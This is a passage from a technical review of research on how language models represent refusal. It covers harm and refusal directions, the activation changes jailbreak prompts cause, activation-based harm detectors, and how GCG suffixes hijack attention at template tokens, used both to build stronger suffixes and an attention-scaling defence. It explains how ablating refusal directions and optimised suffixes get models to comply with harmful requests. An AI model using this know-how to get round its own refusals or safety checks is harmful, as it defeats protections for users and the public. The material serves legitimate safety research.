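s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless requests)

so that a positive s places the request nearer the first group. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly grouped with the other harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused grouped with the harmless ones. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. A difference in means taken at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and one taken at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1.

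Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the models' internals. Adding either direction to harmless requests could cause refusals, so this test could not separate the two. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced a refusal rate of 94%, and adding the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

They therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. An intervention that makes the model classify a harmless request as harmful should change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only makes it more likely to refuse should leave the answer at "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer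 to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

The results for the harmfulness direction are the stronger evidence, because a simple push towards refusal cannot explain why that direction made the model answer "Certainly". The "No" produced by the refusal direction is ambiguous, since "No" is both the correct verdict on a harmless request and a typical opening for a refusal. The experiment supports the reading that the harmfulness direction carries information the model uses both to judge a request and to decide how to respond. This is narrower than Zhao and colleagues' description of the direction as changing the model's "belief" about harm.

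*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) later used this split to describe failures across 18 languages, measuring the harm and refusal signals separately in three models. In many languages, a probe could still detect harm in the activations when the model complied. The model apparently complied because its activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction. In the languages with the least training data, the harm signal itself was weak. The study did not intervene on the activations, so its results are consistent with recognizing harm and refusing being separate steps, but do not establish it.

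### Models without attention

All the models in these experiments are transformers, which rely on attention. A state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba instead reads tokens one after another and updates a running internal state. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether such models represent refusal in the same way.

Each model arranges its activation space differently, so activations from two models cannot be compared number by number. Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same prompts and looked for a mapping from one space to the other. They allowed only rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, because a more flexible mapping might construct a refusal direction in the second model that has no real counterpart in the first. They trained a harm probe on a transformer and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba, where it separated harmful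 from harmless prompts as well as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. Both probes had an AUROC of 1.00, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt always scored above a harmless one (0.5 would be chance).

Perfect scores can hide differences, so they held out the hardest category of prompts entirely. The native probe's score fell to 0.78 and the rotated probe's to 0.75. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the rotated probe's score fell to 0.33. A difference in means can also reflect topic and wording, so they matched harmful and harmless prompts in structure and length. On these pairs, a probe using only surface features scored 0.54, while a probe reading Falcon-Mamba's layer output scored 0.99.

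The causal test transferred the refusal direction from one model to another and removed it there. In all six plotted pairings of source and target, this made the target model comply with harmful requests about as often as removing its own refusal direction did. Transferring and removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and at one of two sites in Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design.

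In Bosco and Srinivasan's steering tests, a refusal direction estimated from a layer's own output controlled refusal, while one estimated from the running total across layers made the generated text degenerate, even in transformers. Arditi and colleagues estimated theirs from the running total and still induced refusal in 13 models, so the effect of where the direction is estimated probably depends on the test and the steering strength.

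This kind of refusal signal does not seem to require attention. It is less clear why the models share it. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute it to a function that every model learns, but these models also learned from overlapping kinds of text and similar examples of refusal, which could produce the same alignment.

### What an intervention establishes about cause

If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, and removing a random direction has much less effect, then the first direction affects refusal in that model. Without the random-direction control, researchers cannot rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have stopped the refusals.

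If a model keeps refusing after researchers remove a direction, that direction may still contribute to refusal in normal operation, because another component can take over. *There Is More to Refusal* cites work on refusal features that stay dormant until a researcher suppresses earlier ones. A test that removes one component at a time would miss both the original component and its backup.

Adding a direction shows that the later layers respond to it, but not that harmful requests ordinarily cause refusal through it. Showing that full chain, from request to direction to refusal, would establish causal mediation. *There Is More to Refusal* states that its interventions test only whether the directions are relevant, not whether they mediate refusal. Arditi and colleagues do claim mediation, and they have a stronger case because the same direction passed both tests.

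Both kinds of intervention can also put the model in a state that it would not normally enter. In the two-number example, removal sets the projection to 0, while the average harmless request has a projection of 1, so the altered request is further from the harmful mean than a typical harmless request is. The model's behavior in such a state may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

### Why a text prompt may not reach the same state

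Someone who can only type text cannot set activations directly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether there is always a prompt that reproduces the state an intervention creates. They proved that, under assumptions they regard as practical, no prompt does so, with probability one. They also illustrated the result on three widely used models.

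A model's vocabulary is fixed, so there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and each puts the model in one particular state. These states are sparse points in a continuous space, so intuitively, shifting one by an arbitrary vector will almost always lead to a state that no such prompt produces. In the two-number example, removal creates the state (0, 4), and there is no reason to expect any sentence to produce exactly those numbers.

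Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the success of an intervention as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. Their theorem concerns only exact equality of internal states, though. An attacker needs only the harmful reply, which a prompt might elicit through a nearby state with the same effect or through a quite different one. The theorem removes the guarantee that a prompt equivalent to the intervention exists, but it does not rule out defeating refusal with prompts, which is plainly possible.

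The relationship does hold in the opposite direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can write the effect of any added instruction as a change to activations:

activations with the instruction = activations without it + Δ

Here Δ depends on the model's weights, both versions of the prompt and the tokens of the reply so far. Removing or adding a refusal direction applies the same simple rule to every request, while a prompt has a more complicated effect that varies from token to token.

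Ordinary text can move a model along the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared hazardous-knowledge questions in open form with the same questions in multiple-choice form. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In multiple-choice form it was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts, and the model almost never refused. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

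Wollschläger and colleagues tried more directly to influence one of their independent directions through text. They ran an automated search for adversarial suffixes that would both suppress the direction and push the model towards complying. The suffixes greatly reduced how strongly the model expressed the direction and succeeded as jailbreaks 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Because the search also aimed for compliance, suppression may not explain all of the successes. The test does show that prompts can suppress at least one direction found by gradient search, even if they cannot reproduce the exact state that removal creates.

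## Observations of what jailbreak prompts change inside a model

Researchers choose the change when they edit activations directly, but they have to observe the changes a jailbreak prompt causes. They do this by running known jailbreaks and recording the activations. Comparing a harmful request inside a jailbreak with the same request on its own isolates what the jailbreak adds, while comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones shows what success depends on. Most studies make only the first comparison, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

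### Do different jailbreaks work the same way?

In a study that first appeared in 2024, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*) examined 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. The types included role-play, unusual output formats, distracting extra tasks and GCG suffixes. The seven chat models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four were easy to jailbreak (two Vicuna models, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and three Llama models refused more reliably. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector:

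v = the average, over many requests, of x(request inside the jailbreak) − x(request alone)

Here x is the activation at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. In the four easier models, the vectors of effective jailbreaks had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 with one another. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian (which did not work as a jailbreak), were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

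Ball and colleagues then subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type while the model processed successful jailbreaks of every type. In the four easier models, the success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less, and for most vectors to under 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. The effect was strongest in Qwen, where at most 1% of the jailbreaks still worked, whichever jailbreak vector was subtracted. But the subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the Vicuna and MPT models, so some of Qwen's new refusals may come from broad disruption of the model rather than from precisely cancelling the jailbreak's effect.

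Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests, which makes 10,500 prompts, though the paper reports 10,800. They ran the prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and HarmBench's classifier labelled each reply. They then trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

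Kirch and colleagues then retrained the probes ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful jailbreak methods and testing on it. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Ministral model that had no explicit safety training. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

However, a probe could score well on familiar methods simply by recognising which method a prompt used, because some methods worked far more often than others. On the Ministral model, half of them succeeded on 26% of requests or fewer, while the best succeeded on more than 90%. Recognising the method would not help with a new one. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, so a probe that ranks new prompts correctly can still score below chance. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have failed to detect universal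 features.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose one jailbreak shifts the activations by (−3, 3, 0) and another by (−3, 0, 3). The two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Subtracting the second shift from the activations of a prompt that uses the first jailbreak cancels the shared −3, which may be enough to restore refusal. A probe trained on the first jailbreak might instead learn to detect a high second coordinate, and would miss the second jailbreak. If the shared shift also occurs when jailbreaks fail, it cannot predict success.

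### Attention heads, paths and concepts

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and weight earlier tokens differently. Yin and colleagues looked for the heads that jailbreaks affect in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using their 378 and 176 pairs of a refused request and a successful jailbreak of it. They measured how strongly each head pushed the activations along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. For each head, they compared the distributions of this score on two kinds of prompt:

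overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Yin and colleagues counted a head as sensitive to harm if its overlap between harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5. They counted such a head as changed by the jailbreak if its overlap between plain and jailbroken harmful requests was also below 0.5.

| Heads sensitive to harm | Llama-2-7B (480 heads examined) | Llama-3-8B (416 heads examined) |
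|---|---|---|
| Much the same under jailbreaks | 43 | 80 |
| Weakened by jailbreaks | 20 | 21 |
| Strengthened by jailbreaks | 19 | 17 |

Most of the weakened heads were in early layers, and most of the strengthened ones were in middle layers. The counts depend heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, 8 heads in Llama-2 and 7 in Llama-3 count as weakened, and with a cutoff of 0.6 the counts rise to 40 and 45.

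Yin and colleagues also suppressed the weakened heads while the models processed plain harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. Suppressing these heads is enough to stop most refusals, but Yin and colleagues note that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

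They then traced each head's score back to the prompt's tokens. The words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads in much the same way. The words the jailbreak added lowered the weakened heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about as much. Some of this contrast follows from how they sorted the heads, but it also suggests that the strengthened heads may respond to the wording of jailbreaks as much as to harm.

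Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, studied the routes that information takes through a model. In an attribution graph, the nodes are features active on a prompt and the edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. The weight A(p) of a path p is the product of the weights of its edges. They measured how far a jailbreak changed each path:

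R(p) = |A(p; jailbreak) − A(p; clean prompt)| / A(p; clean prompt)

Wagle and colleagues averaged R over the 20 strongest paths for the clean prompt. Jailbreaks succeeded in four of 30 prompt pairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and this average had a correlation of 0.46 with success (p = 0.010). The number of suppressed features had no significant correlation with success (−0.13). They take this to mean that jailbreaks bypass safety features without switching them off.

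The experiment cannot support that reading. The clean prompt in each pair was a harmless request, such as one about cooking, rather than the harmful request without its jailbreak. Features that respond to harm would be expected to be mostly inactive on it, leaving little for the jailbreak to suppress. The rerouting measure also did not extend to 500 further pairs on unrelated topics. It was exactly zero for all of them because the two graphs in each pair shared no paths. In the four successful cases, deactivating the three features that had grown most did not restore refusal, although the paper's abstract says that targeted interventions improve robustness.

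In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues gave readable names to some of the changes. They had language models write matched stories that showed a concept or its opposite, such as honesty and deception, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 1,036 concept pairs. They then compared harmful prompts with and without a GCG suffix in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The suffixes shifted the models' activations towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure" before the models had written anything.

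Steering against these shifts reduced the average StrongREJECT score from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along random directions reduced it to 0.377 and 0.332, so about a third of the fall in Qwen came from disturbing the activations in any direction. The steered models refused at most 0.6% of ordinary harmless requests. This is good evidence that the shifts matter for GCG, but the concept names are less certain. Scherbakov and colleagues selected the largest shifts among more than a thousand concepts, and warn that a vector can also respond to a neighbouring concept.

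### Does a jailbroken model still recognise harm?

One explanation of jailbreaks is that they disguise the request, so the model does not detect that it is harmful. Another is that the model detects the harm but complies anyway, either because detecting harm fails to trigger refusal or because the tendency to follow instructions is stronger.

Ball and colleagues supply the main evidence for the first account. They computed a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them that kept most of the wording. The similarity between the activations and this vector rose steeply towards the end of plain harmful requests. It was lower for successful jailbreaks, and clearly lower in most of the models.

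To test whether the drop mattered, they removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction experiment. The table shows how many previously successful jailbreaks still worked.

| Model | Subtracting the full jailbreak vector | Subtracting it without the harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
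| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The harmfulness component accounted for much of the effect in three of these models and hardly any of it in MPT 7B. But a larger drop in the harm signal did not mean a more successful jailbreak. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, where the best jailbreak worked on 97%. One role-play jailbreak lowered the signal relatively little in Qwen and succeeded 96% of the time.

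It is also unclear whether the vector represents harm. Ball and colleagues tested this by adding the vector to harmless questions, which made the models refuse, but Zhao and colleagues showed that this test cannot distinguish a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the instruction's tokens instead of using the last one, the drop shrank in every model except MPT 7B, as one would expect if part of the drop at the last token came from a weaker refusal signal.

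Yin and colleagues defend the second account, arguing that jailbreaks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them, but their own measurements show a substantial loss. In the middle layers of Llama-2, the average size of the heads' activations fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 on jailbroken ones, a drop of 44%. In Llama-3 it fell by 28%. They also read these activations along the refusal direction, so they did not measure harm separately from refusal. The earlier result from Zhao and colleagues supports the second account more directly, because accepted harmful requests still mostly grouped with other harmful ones at the end of the request.

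Two other observations weakly support the same conclusion. Wagle and colleagues plotted Llama-2's activations in two dimensions and found that successful jailbreaks lay among the harmful requests by the fifteenth layer, but a plot of two dimensions out of thousands can easily be misleading. The shift towards "harmful-content generation" that Scherbakov and colleagues found may reflect the reply the model is about to write rather than its assessment of the request.

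On balance, the evidence suggests that jailbreaks commonly weaken the signals these studies measure but usually leave a good part of them intact. It is still unclear how much of the loss concerns harm and how much concerns refusal, and this may differ between types of jailbreak.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The comparisons above lack an important control, harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. A long role-play prompt may shift the activations whatever the request is. To illustrate why this matters, the invented numbers below give the position of an average request along a harmfulness direction, without a jailbreak and inside each of two jailbreaks, A and B.

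| | No jailbreak | Inside jailbreak A | Inside jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless request | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Under both jailbreaks, the measurement for harmful requests drops from 3.0 to 1.8. But A lowers it for every request and keeps most of the difference between harmful and harmless ones, while B nearly eliminates that difference. The model has therefore lost the information about which requests are harmful only under B. Measuring only the harmful requests would not distinguish the two jailbreaks.

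A full experiment would measure this difference along separate directions for harm and refusal, each at the token position where Zhao and colleagues found it. It should derive both directions from plain requests, so that jailbreak wording does not affect them. It should also compare successes with failures on similar requests within each type of jailbreak. If jailbreaks work by hiding harm, the harm signal should be lower in the successes. If the model detects the harm but complies anyway, the harm signal should be about the same in both groups and only the refusal signal should differ.

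Researchers could then test the cause by restoring the harm signal in successful jailbreaks to its level on the plain request, but no higher, since a larger increase could trigger refusals by itself. If refusals return, the loss of the harm signal was part of why the jailbreak worked. Restoring the refusal signal would be less informative, because it should bring refusals back whichever account is right. Researchers could also ask the model whether the jailbroken request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did with plain requests, although a jailbreak's instructions may distort the answer.

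### Detecting harm from activations

The dispute matters for detection because a detector that reads activations can flag a request the model goes on to answer only if information about harm survives the jailbreak. Otherwise the detector will fail along with the refusal, and the developer has to examine something else, such as the reply.

The detector that Yin and colleagues built relies on the first possibility. It takes the output o of each component of the model at the end of the prompt and computes

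s = o · r̂

z = (s − μ) / σ

where r̂ is the refusal direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s on harmless requests. The detector uses only components whose scores overlap by less than 0.3 between harmful and harmless requests. Its final score Z is the average of the m highest z values among them, and it flags the prompt if Z exceeds a threshold.

Averaging only the highest values protects the detector against jailbreaks that suppress a few components. Suppose the detector averages the two highest z values (m = 2) and flags a prompt when that average, Z, exceeds 1.3. If four components have z values of 3.1, 2.5, 0.4 and −1.0, Z is 2.8. If a jailbreak pushes the first component down to −2.0, Z becomes the average of 2.5 and 0.4, or 1.45, and the detector still flags the prompt. The best m ranged from 38 of 952 components in Gemma-2-27B to 875 of 1,055 in Llama-3-8B, so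 this protection is slight in some models.

Yin and colleagues call the method training-free. It needs no gradient training, but it needs labelled examples to choose the components, the value of m, and the threshold.

The detector was scored with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, harmful and harmless, and averages the two results. On a benchmark of 10,000 prompts that includes many attacks, treating Gemma-2-2B's own refusals as a detector scored 0.270, while reading its activations scored 0.976. The activations evidently contained information about harm that did not lead the model to refuse. The detector did worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, correctly passing only 41.8% of a set of them for Llama-3-8B. The model itself accepted 32.9%, and two other methods that need no training passed 29.0% and 5.3%.

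These scores come from test sets in which half the prompts are harmful, a far larger share than a deployed service receives. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about ten false alarms for every true alarm. The test sets also contain no adaptive attacks on the detector.

Kirch and colleagues' probe results suggest that what a detector is trained to predict also matters. A detector trained to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed may learn features specific to particular methods and miss new methods. One trained to recognise harmful requests is more likely to generalise, provided the jailbreak leaves enough of the harm signal intact. No study covered in this report has compared the two on the same new jailbreaks.

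### Small models and narrow sets of requests

Most of these results are correlations between a measurement and a type of prompt, and jailbreak prompts differ from plain requests in more than their effect on refusal. Interventions help, but they also have limits. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to steer models and tested the steering on 100 plain harmful requests. The probes' directions affected compliance on those requests, but this does not establish that jailbreaks act through the same directions.

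Nearly all the experiments used small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and several of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Yin and colleagues began to extend their analysis to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but treat the result as supplementary because too few jailbreaks succeeded. Well-trained small models also yield few successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues tested their vectors on only 37 for Llama 2 13B and 50 for Llama 3.2 3B. A hosted model with different safety training, such as GPT-5, may process jailbreaks differently.

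The range of harms is also narrow. Researchers usually average over a few hundred requests, most of them openly harmful, and treat the result as the direction for harm in general. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single contrast of this kind may not capture harm that varies along several dimensions. The detector's results suggest this is a practical problem. Across seven models, it scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on short, plainly dangerous requests, but between 0.44 and 0.80 on toxic content from real conversations. Qwen3Guard, a dedicated safety classifier, scored 0.82 on those conversations, so the gap probably comes partly from the detector's narrow coverage of harm and partly from the difficulty of the data.

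## One finding about attention used for both attack and defence

Most studies of refusal lead to an attack or a defence, rarely both. Because the models, requests and judges differ between studies, it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gained more from a finding. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoided this problem by studying why some GCG suffixes work on many requests, then using what they found both to strengthen such suffixes and to protect the same models against them. The study was later published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

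### From the suffix to the reply

The study covers three open chat models, with most of the analysis on Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google. The roughly 1,200 single-request suffixes and 741 harmful instructions make nearly 900,000 possible pairs. The suffixes vary widely in universality, so researchers can look for what the strong ones share and the weak ones lack, which they couldn't learn from a single successful suffix.

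Each prompt consists of the harmful request, then the suffix, then the closing template tokens. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last template token. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the suffix cannot change the activations at the request. It can only change the activations at the template tokens or influence the reply tokens directly as the model generates them.

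To find out which of these routes matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout and patching. Knockout blocks a chosen connection. An attention head gives each earlier token j a score s_ij, which measures how relevant that token is to position i, and converts the scores into weights:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (the sum of exp(s_ik) over all tokens k that i can attend to)

Setting s_ij to minus infinity makes w_ij zero, so nothing passes from token j to position i in that head. The other weights increase because the total must still be 1. If a jailbreak fails when researchers block the path from the suffix to the template tokens, but still works when they block a different path, the first path was necessary for the jailbreak.

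In the reverse test, called patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and paste the activations from some position in one run into the other. If pasting the template-token activations from a successful jailbreak into a run that would have ended in refusal makes the model comply, those activations were enough to cause the failure. The two tests follow the same logic as removing and adding a refusal direction, but they locate a route between tokens instead of a direction in activation space.

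Ben-Tov and colleagues concluded that suffixes act mainly through the last template tokens before the reply, a mechanism they call shallow and critical. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the decision to refuse forms partly at these tokens. The weakness is therefore right next to the opening words of the reply, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training.

### The dominance score

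Knockout shows that a route matters but not how heavily a given suffix uses it. For that, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. It relies on the fact that the output of an attention layer at position i is a sum with one term for each token that i attends to:

Attention output at i = c(i←1) + c(i←2) + … + c(i←i)

Each contribution c(i←j) is a vector that combines, across all heads, the weight w_ij with the information each head takes from token j. A token with a large weight may therefore contribute little if the heads take little information from it.

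To score the suffix, researchers add up the contributions of its tokens and take the dot product of that sum with the combined output. This measures how far the suffix's contribution points in the same direction as the output. They then divide by the dot product of the output with itself to get the suffix's share of the output. In this invented example with two numbers per vector, the output is (4, 0).

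| Source | Contribution | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| One strong suffix token | (2, 1) | 50% |
| The other suffix tokens | (1, 0) | 25% |
| The harmful request | (0.5, −1) | 12.5% |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0) | 12.5% |

The suffix accounts for three quarters of what attention adds at this position, and the request accounts for an eighth. The request's activations are intact and the template token can still attend to them, but they have little effect on the result. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking, and found that GCG suffixes do it unusually aggressively. Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.55 at one layer.

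### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. If the correlation is linear, dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30), so two suffixes with the same dominance score can differ greatly in how many requests they unlock. The figure also comes from a single layer. If researchers choose a layer because the relationship looks strongest there, it will probably be somewhat weaker on new suffixes.

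One likely reason for the gap is that dominance measures how much the suffix contributes, not what it contributes. A long string of irrelevant text might dominate the template tokens without making the model any more willing to help. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the content more directly by comparing properties of suffixes. The property most strongly linked to transfer across models was the "suffix push", the distance by which a suffix moves the activations away from the refusal direction. In some models, transfer also depended a good deal on how closely the request aligned with the refusal direction before a suffix was added. Universality averages over all 741 instructions, which hides such differences between them.

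The two measures may describe different parts of the same process. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* studied attention sinks, tokens such as punctuation marks that receive far more attention from later tokens than their meaning seems to justify. It found that suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and that the changes they cause lie along the refusal direction and gradually suppress it from layer to layer. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, while weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These figures are maximums, but they come from changing the sinks directly, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation across suffixes.

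*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* traced GCG's effect to two stages in four classifiers of the BERT family (models that read a whole text at once and label it instead of writing replies). The adversarial signal first forms in early-layer MLP activations at the suffix's positions, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text. Separately optimised attacks converged on the same small set of MLP neurons.

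Chat models may not work the same way, since a classifier has no reply to begin and no template tokens to hijack. Even if they did, the finding would not contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues, because an attention knockout stops the signal whether attention created it or only delivered it. The difference matters more to a defender than to an attacker, since a defender could block the delivery or train the model not to form the signal.

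An account based on suffixes also covers only strings that follow the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compared attention in successful GCG attacks that put the string before the request with attention in successful attacks that put it after, in Vicuna, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Unlike a suffix, a string placed before the request can change the activations at the request's tokens, because those tokens can attend to it. The path from the string to the template tokens may still matter in such attacks, but the string can also act through the request's tokens.

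### Strengthening the effect and suppressing it

Ben-Tov and colleagues first used the finding for an attack. They changed the GCG search to strengthen hijacking, which raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9%, from 2.1% to 9.5% and from 35.1% to 38.6% in the three models, with no extra computation. This also tests the explanation further, since there would be less reason to expect increasing dominance to help if it were only a side effect of whatever makes a suffix universal. The smallest of the three gains is weak, though.

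The defence does the opposite. It changes how the model processes a prompt and leaves the weights as they are. A defender doesn't know in advance whether a message contains a suffix or where it begins, so the method has to work on the whole message:

1. As the model reads the prompt, the defence splits the attention output at the template tokens into the separate contributions of the tokens in the user's message.
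2. It ranks those contributions by strength and selects a small share of the strongest.
3. It multiplies the selected contributions by a factor well below 1 and leaves the others unchanged.
4. The model adds the contributions up as usual and continues.

If the defence cuts the strongest contribution in the invented example, (2, 1), to a tenth of its size, the output changes from (4, 0) to (2.2, −0.9), which changes the shares too.

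| Source | Contribution after the defence | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| One strong suffix token | (0.2, 0.1) | 6% |
| The other suffix tokens | (1, 0) | 39% |
| The harmful request | (0.5, −1) | 35% |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0) | 19% |

The request's share rises from an eighth to about a third, although its own contribution is unchanged. The defence leaves most of the adversarial suffix in place and only stops a few tokens from outweighing the rest.

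On the study's test prompts, attack success fell from about 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% in the three models, with small losses on general benchmarks. The method also scales down the strongest contributions in harmless messages, where they may come from important words. The losses are probably small because the model does not depend on the template tokens alone for the content of a question. Each new token in the reply can attend to the user's words again.

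General benchmarks can miss a defence's side effects, because a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a later defence that learns which attention heads to scale and by how much. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence let through 98.0% of 500 ordinary requests, but the model refused 13.2% of 250 harmless requests written to look harmful.

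### Comparing the two gains

The defence removed between 36 and 51 percentage points of attack success, while the attack added between 3.5 and 9.7 points of universality. These figures are on different scales, so they don't show that the defenders did better. The attack figures are averages over suffixes that mostly fail, and the defence figures start from prompts that mostly succeed. The starting rate of about 60% depends on the mix of prompts Ben-Tov and colleagues used, and a mix with fewer working jailbreaks would have started lower and left less to remove.

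| Across the three models | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | up 3.5 to 9.7 | down 36 to 51 |
| Change as a ratio | multiplied by 1.1 to 4.5 | divided by 2.5 to 6.7 |
| Share of cases that changed, on balance | 5% to 11% of failures became successes | 60% to 85% of successes became failures |

The ratios are fairer than the percentage-point changes, but a high starting rate limits how large they can be. A suffix that already works on 35.1% of instructions can't become 4.5 times as universal, so the factor of 1.1 looks worse than it would have from a lower start. The last row allows for this and also favours the defence.

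Another way to put the two on one scale is to apply the defence to the universality figures. If it stopped 60% to 85% of successes whatever the suffix, it would lower an average universality of 11.2% by about 7 to 9.5 points. The guided search added 9.7 points to the same figure. On that footing the two gains are about the same size. Stacking them gives the defender a modest lead:

| Ordinary GCG, no defence | Guided search, no defence | Guided search, with the defence (estimate) |
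|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 20.9% | 3% to 8% |
| 2.1% | 9.5% | 1% to 4% |
| 35.1% | 38.6% | 6% to 15% |

In two of the three models the defence would more than undo the stronger attack, and in the third the result could go either way. This estimate rests on an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. A defence aimed at hijacking might work better against suffixes that hijack attention more strongly, or those suffixes might have enough influence to succeed despite it.

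Some of the defence's effect may also have little to do with hijacking. GCG suffixes are fragile, and untargeted disturbances can break them. Ball and colleagues found that even subtracting a random vector stopped a good share of known jailbreaks. Scaling down the same number of contributions chosen at random would show how much of the fall from 60% comes from picking the right ones. The attack also needs a comparison with the best search that ignores attention, since a gain over plain GCG is only weak evidence that the attack would help someone who has other methods available.

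Who can use each gain also depends on whether the developer releases the weights or hosts the model. The defence is a step in the computation that isn't built into the weights, so someone who downloads a model to misuse it will leave that step out. The guided search needs gradients, so it works against a hosted model only if the attacks it finds on another model transfer. Even if the two gains were equal in size, the attack would therefore matter more for released weights and the defence for hosted models.

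### Attackers who know about the defence

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on existing suffixes that were not designed to get past it. An attacker who knows that the defence scales down the model's strongest contributions could search on the defended model for suffixes that depend on other contributions. The reported rates of 9%, 16% and 24% are therefore the best case for the defender, and such an attacker may succeed much more often. Nobody appears to have tested this defence against such an attacker since. Later work has tested related attention defences this way, with encouraging but inconclusive results.

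*Attention Slipping* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that a model gives less attention to the harmful request as a jailbreak takes effect. Its defence sharpens attention by dividing the scores by a temperature T below 1 before converting them into weights. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the weight at T = 1 and 99% at T = 0.2. In the test, GCG attacked the defended model, so its search could adapt to the defence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack's success rate was 63% without sharpening and 11% at T = 0.2.

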